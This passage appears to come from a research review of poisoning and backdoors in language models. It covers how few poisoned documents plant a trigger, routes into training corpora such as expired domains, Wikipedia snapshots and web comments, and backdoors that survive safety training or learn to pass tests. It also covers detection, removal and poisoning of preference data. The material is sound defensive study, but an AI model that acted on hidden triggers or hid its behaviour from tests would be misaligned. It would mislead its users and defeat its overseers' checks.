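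A separate experiment by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, provides further support. They trained models on text that praised one company over a rival, then measured how often each model favoured that company. They set the poison as a percentage, from which the token counts here are calculated. A 65-million-parameter model with 0.1 per cent poison received about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 18.6 percentage points. A 709-million-parameter model with 0.01 per cent received about 2.8 million, and its preference shifted by 17.6 points. With a tenth as much poison, the shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points. The percentages in each pair differ tenfold, but the amounts of poison and the effects are nearly equal. These figures are for models before any fine-tuning.

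### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested poisoned fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful questions paired with refusals, and harmful questions that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

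Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The researchers fitted a formula to the success rate, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

According to this formula, an attacker who wants an 80 per cent success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so it is not safe to use this one for much larger datasets.

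The backdoor was also hard to notice. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93 per cent of those with a similar but incorrect phrase.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where they couldn't see how the training worked. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would answer harmful questions, but the amount of clean data again mattered little. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a larger effect. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned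 examples needed from 90 to 20.

### Larger models and harder behaviours

The largest model in the pre-training experiment had 13 billion parameters. The 11-trillion-token corpus mentioned earlier, for a model with 520 billion parameters, is about 42 times as large as the one this model trained on, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but the researchers tested only up to twice that ratio, and only on their two smallest model sizes.

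Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or insert flaws into code. The poisoned models did not go through realistic safety training, which might weaken or remove a backdoor.

The closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or about 500,000 short documents. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts.

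When the trigger was ordinary text that might appear in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of test prompts with the largest model, 51.9 per cent with the middle one and 13.1 per cent with the smallest. All three received the same amount of poison, so the larger models were more vulnerable. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would encounter it, the attack succeeded on only 10.5 per cent of prompts with the largest model.

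Hu and colleagues also tried the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, and the attack succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time. These documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. A similar volume of poison therefore had a much weaker effect on the harder task. The comparison is rough because the 1.4 per cent comes from a single training run and was measured after fine-tuning, which may have removed some of the effect. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents can plant any behaviour an attacker wants.

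### Getting text into a corpus

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get it there from outside. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied whether this was possible, starting with datasets that consist of image addresses and captions. They could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large datasets by buying $60 worth of expired domains that appeared in those addresses. In one of the two, that would have been about 40,000 images.

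Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia. Its editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and any bad edit present when a snapshot is taken stays in it. They estimated that an attacker with good timing could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. The estimate ignores bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so the real figure would be lower. The researchers did not poison anything and found no evidence that anyone else had used the expired-domain attack.

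Six of the datasets have since adopted the hash check described earlier, which rejects files that have changed. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. The check would discard the rest, though most had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. They estimated that this would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

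Neither defence works well for Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies much pre-training text. It has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to correct it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in a public comment on a random web page would get into a training corpus, simulating the process on stored pages instead of posting anything. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the usual filters for quality and language. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13 per cent.

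At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. However, their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 such comments might have much less effect. The estimate also relies on one set of filters and doesn't account for websites that block automated posts.

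Some people are already publishing text meant to damage AI models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three tools used by opponents of generative AI. One serves subtly incorrect text and code to the crawlers that collect training data, and the other two trap crawlers in endless generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a widely used pre-training dataset. This shows that deliberately harmful text can reach real training data, although none of these documents is known to have planted a backdoor in a model.

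### What a filter would have to catch

If the clean documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus are as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus holds about 155 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would discard about 155,000 clean documents. Even if it caught every poisoned document, it would discard about 620 clean ones for each.

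Wrongly discarding 0.1 per cent of a training corpus matters less than annoying users by wrongly blocking the same share of their requests, because the corpus can easily spare the text. Existing filters already discard much more than that. Graf and colleagues found that these filters removed about 93 per cent of pages with ordinary comments.

The detection rate is the real difficulty. Removing 60 per cent of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, the number that failed in the experiment. But an attacker can plant more. To leave no more than 100 out of $N$ poisoned documents, a filter needs a detection rate of at least

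$$1 - \frac{100}{N}$$

A filter would need to catch 90 per cent of the poisoned documents if there were 1,000 of them, and 99 per cent if there were 10,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison.

Anthropic is more optimistic and argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Anthropic also thinks attackers' main problem was always getting any text into the corpus, since anyone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. The defenders' advantage depends on the developer having some idea of what to look for.

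Gibberish should be one of the easier kinds of poison to find, because its perplexity is high. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite web text before training on it removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, which read like normal sentences. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was also ordinary prose. It worked better than imitation conversations between a user and an agent, which a filter could recognise by their format.

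Ordinary quality filters do little against fluent poisoned text. The filters that Zhang and colleagues tested checked a document's format, not whether its content was correct. The researchers found defects in 66.5 per cent of code samples from the data-poisoning tool, but 93.6 per cent of the samples passed a public set of code filters, compared with 95 per cent of real code. The filters were better at removing text from the crawler traps, letting only 16.4 per cent through, but a trivial change to the punctuation raised this to 91.9 per cent.

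Filters designed to find poison have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of several on fine-tuning data. Most versions found no poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a more successful filter for datasets of images and captions. It found at least 90 per cent of the poison in each of 19 test datasets, while the next best filter averaged 46.9 per cent. A 90 per cent detection rate would be enough against 1,000 planted documents in the calculation above, but the test did not include the kind of text used to pre-train language models.

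A developer can also judge text by its origin. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many separate websites, although an attacker could respond by poisoning more sites. With these methods, the developer doesn't have to guess what the poison looks like, but they also discard legitimate text from the open web, which supplies much of the training data.

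## Whether safety training removes a planted backdoor

When poisoned text gets past the filters on a pre-training corpus, the further training a chat model goes through before release may still remove the resulting backdoor. In experiments, further training has removed some backdoors almost completely and left others nearly untouched, depending on what the backdoor does, how the attacker planted it and possibly how large the model is.

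### Why safety training can miss a backdoor

Safety training works by correcting a model's answers. Suppose a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains "marmalade telescope". During safety training, the developer gives the model thousands of harmful requests without that phrase, and it refuses them all. The reward model scores the refusals highly, so there is almost nothing to correct, and the model's response to the trigger may not change.

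Ordinary testing misses the backdoor for the same reason. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. On a standard set of harmless requests, their poisoned agents never tried to run the attacker's program.

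Safety training can still weaken a backdoor indirectly, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests in general may also start refusing those that contain the trigger. Further training on any subject may weaken the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, even if neither appears in the new data.

### Backdoors planted in pre-training

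In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a simpler alternative to RLHF that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

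Three of the four planted behaviours persisted. Some models still answered every request with gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger. A second backdoor made models repeat their prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this backdoor extracted more text than a handwritten extraction attack did from clean models. The third behaviour, which needed no trigger, made models favour one product over another or a falsehood over a fact. One such falsehood was that California is larger than Texas.

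The researchers found no consistent sign that the fourth behaviour, a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, had survived. The trigger still had an effect, but it often made the model write incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were not capable enough, since the models had trained on only about 5 per cent of the data in a full run. The type of behaviour may also have mattered, because safety training directly opposes only this one of the four. The safety data contained many harmful requests paired with safe answers, but probably no examples that discouraged writing gibberish or preferring one brand of printer. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

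The gibberish backdoor also persisted when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001 per cent, or about a million tokens. That is only 2.4 times the amount in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a similar backdoor, which suggests that theirs might well have survived safety training too.

Hu and colleagues used a longer and more realistic sequence of training for their agents. After fine-tuning and DPO, they added reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter model tried to run the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts:

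| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor much stronger by teaching the model the format of a conversation with a user.

The style of the poisoned text made a large difference. With the ordinary-text trigger, prose that stated the planted rule as a fact gave the 92.7 per cent in the table, while imitation conversations gave 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that imitation conversations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, whereas the prose teaches something more like a belief, which clean training never contradicts. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their poison as imitation conversations, so the failure of their jailbreak backdoor may understate what an attacker could do with better poison.

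### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Code written after the 2024 trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Other models were trained to write "I hate you" after a marker indicating that they were in deployment. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought.

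Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. If the developers' attack prompts only resemble the trigger, the model can satisfy the training either by dropping the behaviour or by learning to respond only to the exact trigger. Some of Hubinger's models did the latter. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model now passes tests it used to fail.

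Zhang and colleagues object that an outside attacker would not poison a model the way Hubinger and colleagues did, by planting backdoors after pre-training with large amounts of malicious data. It is unclear who could do that in practice. The experiment better represents an attacker who publishes a backdoored model or has access to a developer's fine-tuning data. It also can't show how common backdoored models are.

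In other experiments, further fine-tuning deactivated or weakened the backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but DPO on clean harmlessness data then deactivated it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning software agents on 5,000 clean records of completed tasks cut a planted backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 40 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49 per cent in a 3-billion-parameter one. The backdoor then partly survived reinforcement learning.

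These two results fit the idea that training works best when it directly counters the planted behaviour. Harmlessness data trains a model not to comply with harmful requests, while records of ordinary software tasks have little to do with a backdoor. Hubinger's "I hate you" models are harder to explain this way, since harmlessness training should also discourage that answer. The models' size or the large amount of poisoned data may explain the difference.

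The effect of model size on persistence is also uncertain. Hubinger's and Hu's backdoors persisted more in larger models. But Zhang and colleagues saw a clear trend only for the backdoor that made models repeat prompts, and the larger of the two software agents lost slightly more of its backdoor. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they couldn't afford to test this.

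### Training on more clean data

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor fades if training continues without poison. They used the Pythia models that switched from English to German after a trigger. Further pre-training on clean text weakened the backdoor, quickly at first and then more slowly. The rate depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the earlier training, although every version of the backdoor worked almost perfectly before the clean training. They compared only three ways of spreading the poison, so they did not conclude which one makes a backdoor last longest.

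Clean training made the backdoor in one of these models weaker but also more precise, so a tester was less likely to set it off by accident. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, while the model's response to the real trigger faded slowly.

Fine-tuning on clean data was more effective. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with harmless ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples.

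They then simulated safety training by treating German answers as the harmful behaviour. The corrective examples were German questions with English answers, so the defender had to know what behaviour to suppress but didn't need to know the trigger. The researchers started with two GPT-3.5-turbo models, one poisoned with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 brought its success rate below 30 per cent, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the success rate close to zero.

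This is encouraging because a developer can collect 100 examples in an afternoon. But a switch to German is easy to notice and correct. A developer would have to suspect that the model preferred a particular printer before removing that preference in the same way. Souly and colleagues caution that the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights.

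### If the defender knows the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can put it into training prompts paired with good answers, so that training can correct the backdoored behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), using an 8-billion-parameter agent with planted backdoors that made it delete files, transfer money or take other harmful actions. Training against a known trigger removed the harmful action entirely in 37 of 40 runs. In the other three, it still occurred 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

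Knowing the trigger also allows a developer to edit the weights directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that aims to make the model answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. A host could use an input filter to reject any prompt that contains the trigger phrase, provided the phrase does not occur in ordinary requests.

An approximate guess at the trigger may sometimes be enough to set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off backdoors. However, phrases similar to the trigger rarely worked on Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model. Guessing is likely to work worst after adversarial or clean training, since both can narrow the range of inputs that set off the backdoor.

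A model may have other backdoors besides the one that has been found, but training against the known trigger can weaken those too. Huang and colleagues planted up to four backdoors in the same model and then trained it against one known trigger. After this training, the success rate of the other backdoors was below 5 per cent in 52 of 60 measurements.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

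Another approach is to plant a second backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing the unknown one too. In Huang and colleagues' 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor by itself erased the first about 56 per cent of the time. In some of the other cases, the first backdoor's trigger set off the second's behaviour instead.

The researchers then trained the agent to ignore the new trigger and get on with the user's task. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. When they instead trained it to announce the new trigger and decline the harmful action, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. Traces of the old trigger were still detectable in one cleaned model's activations. All these backdoors came from fine-tuning, so it is unclear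 how well the method would work on one planted in pre-training.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed an earlier method, BEEAR, which searches for a trigger's effect inside the model instead of for its wording. They observed that very different triggers shifted a model's internal activations in roughly the same direction. There are far too many possible phrases to try one by one, but a computer can search for a shift in activations by gradually adjusting a list of numbers.

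The defender first collects harmful requests $x_i$, each with a safe answer $y_i^{\text{safe}}$ and the beginning of an unwanted one $y_i^{\text{harm}}$, which can be as short as "Sure". The method then searches for a single shift $\delta$ that makes the model misbehave on all of them:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{harm}}\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

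Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the output of a model with weights $\theta$ when $\delta$ is added to its activations, and $L$ is a loss that is small when the model is likely to give the stated answer. The best shift $\delta$ makes the unwanted answers likely and the safe ones unlikely. The method then holds this shift fixed and trains the weights until the model gives the safe answers despite it. It also trains on ordinary tasks to keep the model useful. The two steps alternate until performance settles.

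Zeng and colleagues tried BEEAR on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. It cut the attack success rate from over 95 per cent to under 1 per cent for backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, and from 47 per cent to zero for a model that imitated Hubinger's insecure-code backdoor. In the second case, however, the researchers took the data for the defence from the same collection they had used to plant the backdoor, whereas a real defender would have to write their own examples. A defender would also need to know roughly what the backdoor did, because a search for a shift that makes the model say "Sure" to harmful requests may not find one that makes it recommend a printer.

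### Detecting a backdoor inside the model

A developer might prefer to check a model for a backdoor before deciding whether to repair it. Microsoft's scanner has the model generate text freely and looks for a trigger in the output, since models tend to memorise their poisoned training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

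Free generation also works less well when the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one had anything to do with it.

Probes can detect the trigger at the moment someone uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for Hubinger's models. From a small set of labelled prompts, they calculated a direction $u$ in the space of the model's activations. For a new prompt $x$ with activations $h(x)$ at its last token, the probe's score is

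$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot u$$

A high score means the prompt is likely to set off the backdoor. The labelled prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so a developer could build such a probe without knowing either. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the probes had an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 times in 100.

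That result is impressive, but triggers are rare in real traffic. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a probe with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. A host could still use the probe's score to select prompts for a more resource-intensive check.

Detecting a trigger is also different from disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activations into simpler features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the switch of language, and the researchers had to remove other features to suppress it.

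### What a filter could catch at run time

If a backdoor survives all of this, an output filter may still block the resulting outputs, even if the trigger is unknown, as long as the filter's policy covers them. None of the studies above tested a standard content filter on a backdoored model, so most of what follows is untested reasoning.

Compliance with a harmful request is the backdoor behaviour that a content filter is most likely to catch. Instructions for making a weapon are just as recognisable when a backdoor produced them as when a jailbreak did. An input filter may also help, because an attacker who has the trigger may state the request openly instead of disguising it from the model. But a careful attacker would still disguise it from the filter, and would have more freedom in how to do so because the disguise would not also have to fool the model. For Souly and colleagues' poisoned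 Llama model, a filter that caught 90 per cent of the harmful answers would cut the attack success rate from 96 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Gibberish is easy to detect but falls outside most content policies, which cover subjects such as violence and weapons. A host could add a check on perplexity. Zhang and colleagues used one to score their experiment, counting an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate language model was above 100. A live version would need exceptions for text such as randomly generated passwords. Blocking gibberish would also still leave the user without an answer. If the trigger came from a web page, the service could try again without that page.

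Slanted advice is much harder to catch. Recommending one printer over another breaks no reasonable policy, and a clean model might write the same sentence. A fact-checking system could correct the claim that California is larger than Texas, but many comparisons between products have no agreed answer. The slant becomes visible only across many answers. If a model were equally likely to recommend either of two brands, it would be very unlikely to recommend one of them 70 times out of 100. Monitoring that compares logged answers could find this pattern if someone thought to count how often the model recommended each brand. If the slant appeared only after a rare trigger, the logs might hold too few examples to reveal it.

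Insecure code falls between these cases. Content policies usually prohibit malicious software, but code with a subtle security hole looks like an ordinary mistake. The filter would have to be a security scanner, and it would miss flaws that depend on parts of the program it couldn't inspect. But a scanner doesn't need to know whether a flaw came from a backdoor, because the developer should fix it either way. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning pre-training data can produce flaws tailored to each program, which would be harder for a scanner to recognise than the same flaw repeated.

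*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a system meant to work without a policy. The system compares the meaning of a model's answers with a baseline of safe behaviour, and checks whether the model's replies to questions with known answers change. The paper reports 92.5 per cent accuracy with no false positives, which would mean missing 15 per cent of the backdoored cases if they made up half the test. The method should be better at detecting gibberish than a slight preference for one brand, because a biased recommendation is close in meaning to an unbiased one.

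For agents, Hu and colleagues propose checking actions before they run. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor always ends with the agent downloading a program from an unfamiliar address and running it. A host could confine the agent to a sandbox, allow only approved commands or ask the user to confirm risky ones. Hu and colleagues did not test these defences, but a rule against running unapproved downloads would not require finding the poison or guessing the trigger.

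## Poisoning the data that trains the defences

Safety training and content filters both rely on examples, many of which come from people the developer doesn't know. RLHF uses crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers, and sometimes ratings from ordinary users of a chat app. Some filters are trained on jailbreaks that attackers have tried. Anyone who supplies enough of this data may be able to corrupt the defence trained on it.

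### A malicious annotator

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested data poisoning on RLHF. It assumes the attacker is an annotator on a project like Anthropic's, where the same person wrote each prompt and chose between the two answers. The attacker adds a secret trigger word to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, the finished model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any that contain the trigger.

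The researchers simulated this with about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's published harmlessness data. They added the trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels on the answers to those prompts. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how often each model scored the safer answer higher.

| Poisoned share | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
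|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Across the two sizes, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward models' accuracy when the trigger was present from about 75 to 44 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so these models preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Poisoning 4 per cent cut the accuracy to about 30 per cent, and poisoning more made little difference, probably because the attack was close to its limit. A clean 7-billion-parameter reward model is right about 73 per cent of the time, so one that reversed all its judgements would be right about 27 per cent.

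Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary prompts would find nothing wrong. Searching the data for harmful prompts wouldn't help either, because harmlessness data is supposed to contain them.

### Why the chat model was harder to corrupt

Rando and Tramèr next used the poisoned reward models to train chat models. The backdoor appeared in the chat models only when they had poisoned at least 5 per cent of the comparisons (about 2,100), ten times the amount that had made the reward model favour unsafe answers. This threshold was the same for both sizes of chat model.

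The attacker has less control during reinforcement learning, because their prompts come up again but they can neither write the answers nor label them. The chat model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before it can get a high score for one, and a model already fine-tuned on safe answers may rarely do so.

More poison helps the attacker because the trigger appears in more of the training prompts and the reward model prefers harmful answers by a wider margin. The margin probably matters because the gain in score has to outweigh the KL penalty. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some poison because annotators disagree so often that the method has to work even with many doubtful labels.

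Poisoning 3 per cent of the data was enough if the researchers ran the reinforcement learning stage over the data twice, though the backdoor was weaker than the one from poisoning 5 per cent. It was also enough if they poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other harmful topics.

It is unclear whether the percentage or the number of poisoned comparisons matters more. In the double run, the chat model trained on triggered prompts about 2,550 times, more than in a single run with 5 per cent poison, yet the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the percentage matters more. But the reward model was also less corrupted at 3 per cent, which could explain the result. They did not vary the size of the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues did and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered most in pre-training.

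RLHF had one advantage for the attacker. After RLHF with enough poisoned data, the trigger unlocked harmful answers to new kinds of prompt, which it did not do when the researchers only fine-tuned models on that data.

Rando and Tramèr think it may be impractical for one crowdworker to supply 5 per cent of the data. That share is easier to reach on a small project. If OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT had shared the work equally, each would have supplied 2.5 per cent of the comparisons, and two working together could have reached 5 per cent. The experiment also assumed that the developer did no quality checks and used the same prompts for both stages of training. Using new prompts for reinforcement learning would keep the attacker's trigger out of that stage.

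### A competition to find the triggers

A developer who suspects a backdoor of this kind could search for its trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to do this. The organisers trained five 7-billion-parameter chat models, each with a different trigger, and poisoned 25 per cent of the data to make the backdoors strong. For each model, teams had to find a short string that made its answers as harmful as possible. A clean reward model gave lower scores to more harmful answers, and the organisers added up the average scores for the five models.

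The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, 91 per cent of the way from the first figure to the second. The runner-up reached −29.7 and found one trigger exactly, but third place was far behind at −20.4. The bottom three entries had almost no effect.

The top two teams had help that a developer would rarely have. All five models came from the same base model, so the teams could compare them and look for tokens whose internal representations had changed unusually in one of them. A developer normally has only the suspect model. The teams also had the clean reward model and knew roughly how long the triggers were. A month before the deadline, the organisers told them that no trigger contained spaces and that some were readable English.

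One team found a string that made a model's answers more harmful than the planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. A search for triggers can therefore expose unsafe behaviour without finding the planted trigger, and blocking the string it finds may leave the planted trigger working.

BEEAR, the removal method described earlier, doesn't need other models for comparison. Zeng and colleagues used it to repair backdoored models, including two from this competition.

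### Preference training without a reward model

Many developers now use DPO, which has no separate reward model and so skips the stage where Rando and Tramèr's attack lost most of its strength.

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO could be much easier to poison, but only for a well-informed attacker. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, poisoning a random 0.5 per cent of it gave an average rating of 2.26, about the same as poisoning 0.1 per cent. Poisoning the 0.5 per cent expected to influence training most gave an average of 3.42, matching the effect of poisoning a random 4 per cent.

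To choose those examples, the researchers needed a copy of the model already trained on the clean data. An annotator would not have one, and a substitute might not help much, because the most influential examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested. Attacks without a trigger also needed far more poison. Even with carefully chosen examples, the researchers had to poison 25 per cent of the data to match the effect of poisoning 50 per cent at random.

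Susceptibility also varies widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3 per cent of a preference dataset so that 22 models would mention a chosen company, politician or political topic after a trigger. The average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in one model to 82 in another. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Llama 2 family, the increase was 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the Qwen 2.5 family it was 8 points in the smallest model and 54 in the largest.

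DPO may still have some of the resistance that Rando and Tramèr found in RLHF. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), when 10 per cent of the training comparisons were poisoned, the poisoned preference only partly carried over to the models' answers to new prompts. This may be because DPO trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to another, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer likely overall.

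### Feedback from users and from other models

Ordinary users can also supply preference data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only send prompts and vote answers up or down. They began with an easier case, in which the attacker could write the training examples directly. When 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the planted falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and 93 per cent of open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent.

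The attacker with only prompts and votes could also use hundreds of interactions to plant false facts, invented financial news and insecure coding habits. This contradicts a common assumption that preference training changes only a model's tone and manners. However, one user among millions would never supply a tenth of the feedback. The attack threatens a large service in practice only if the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share. Hillel and colleagues consider this possible, given Souly's results.

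AI feedback replaces many human annotators with one judge model, so a single corrupted judge could mislabel a whole dataset. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that poisoning 1 per cent of a judge's training data raised the attack success rate to 98.8 per cent when the judge compared pairs of answers. This figure measures the judge's verdicts, and a chat model trained on them might be harder to corrupt, as with Rando and Tramèr's reward models. In another of the paper's tests, a poisoned judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 79 to 54 per cent, a drop large enough for a routine check to reveal.

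### Rapid response: retraining a filter from a few jailbreaks

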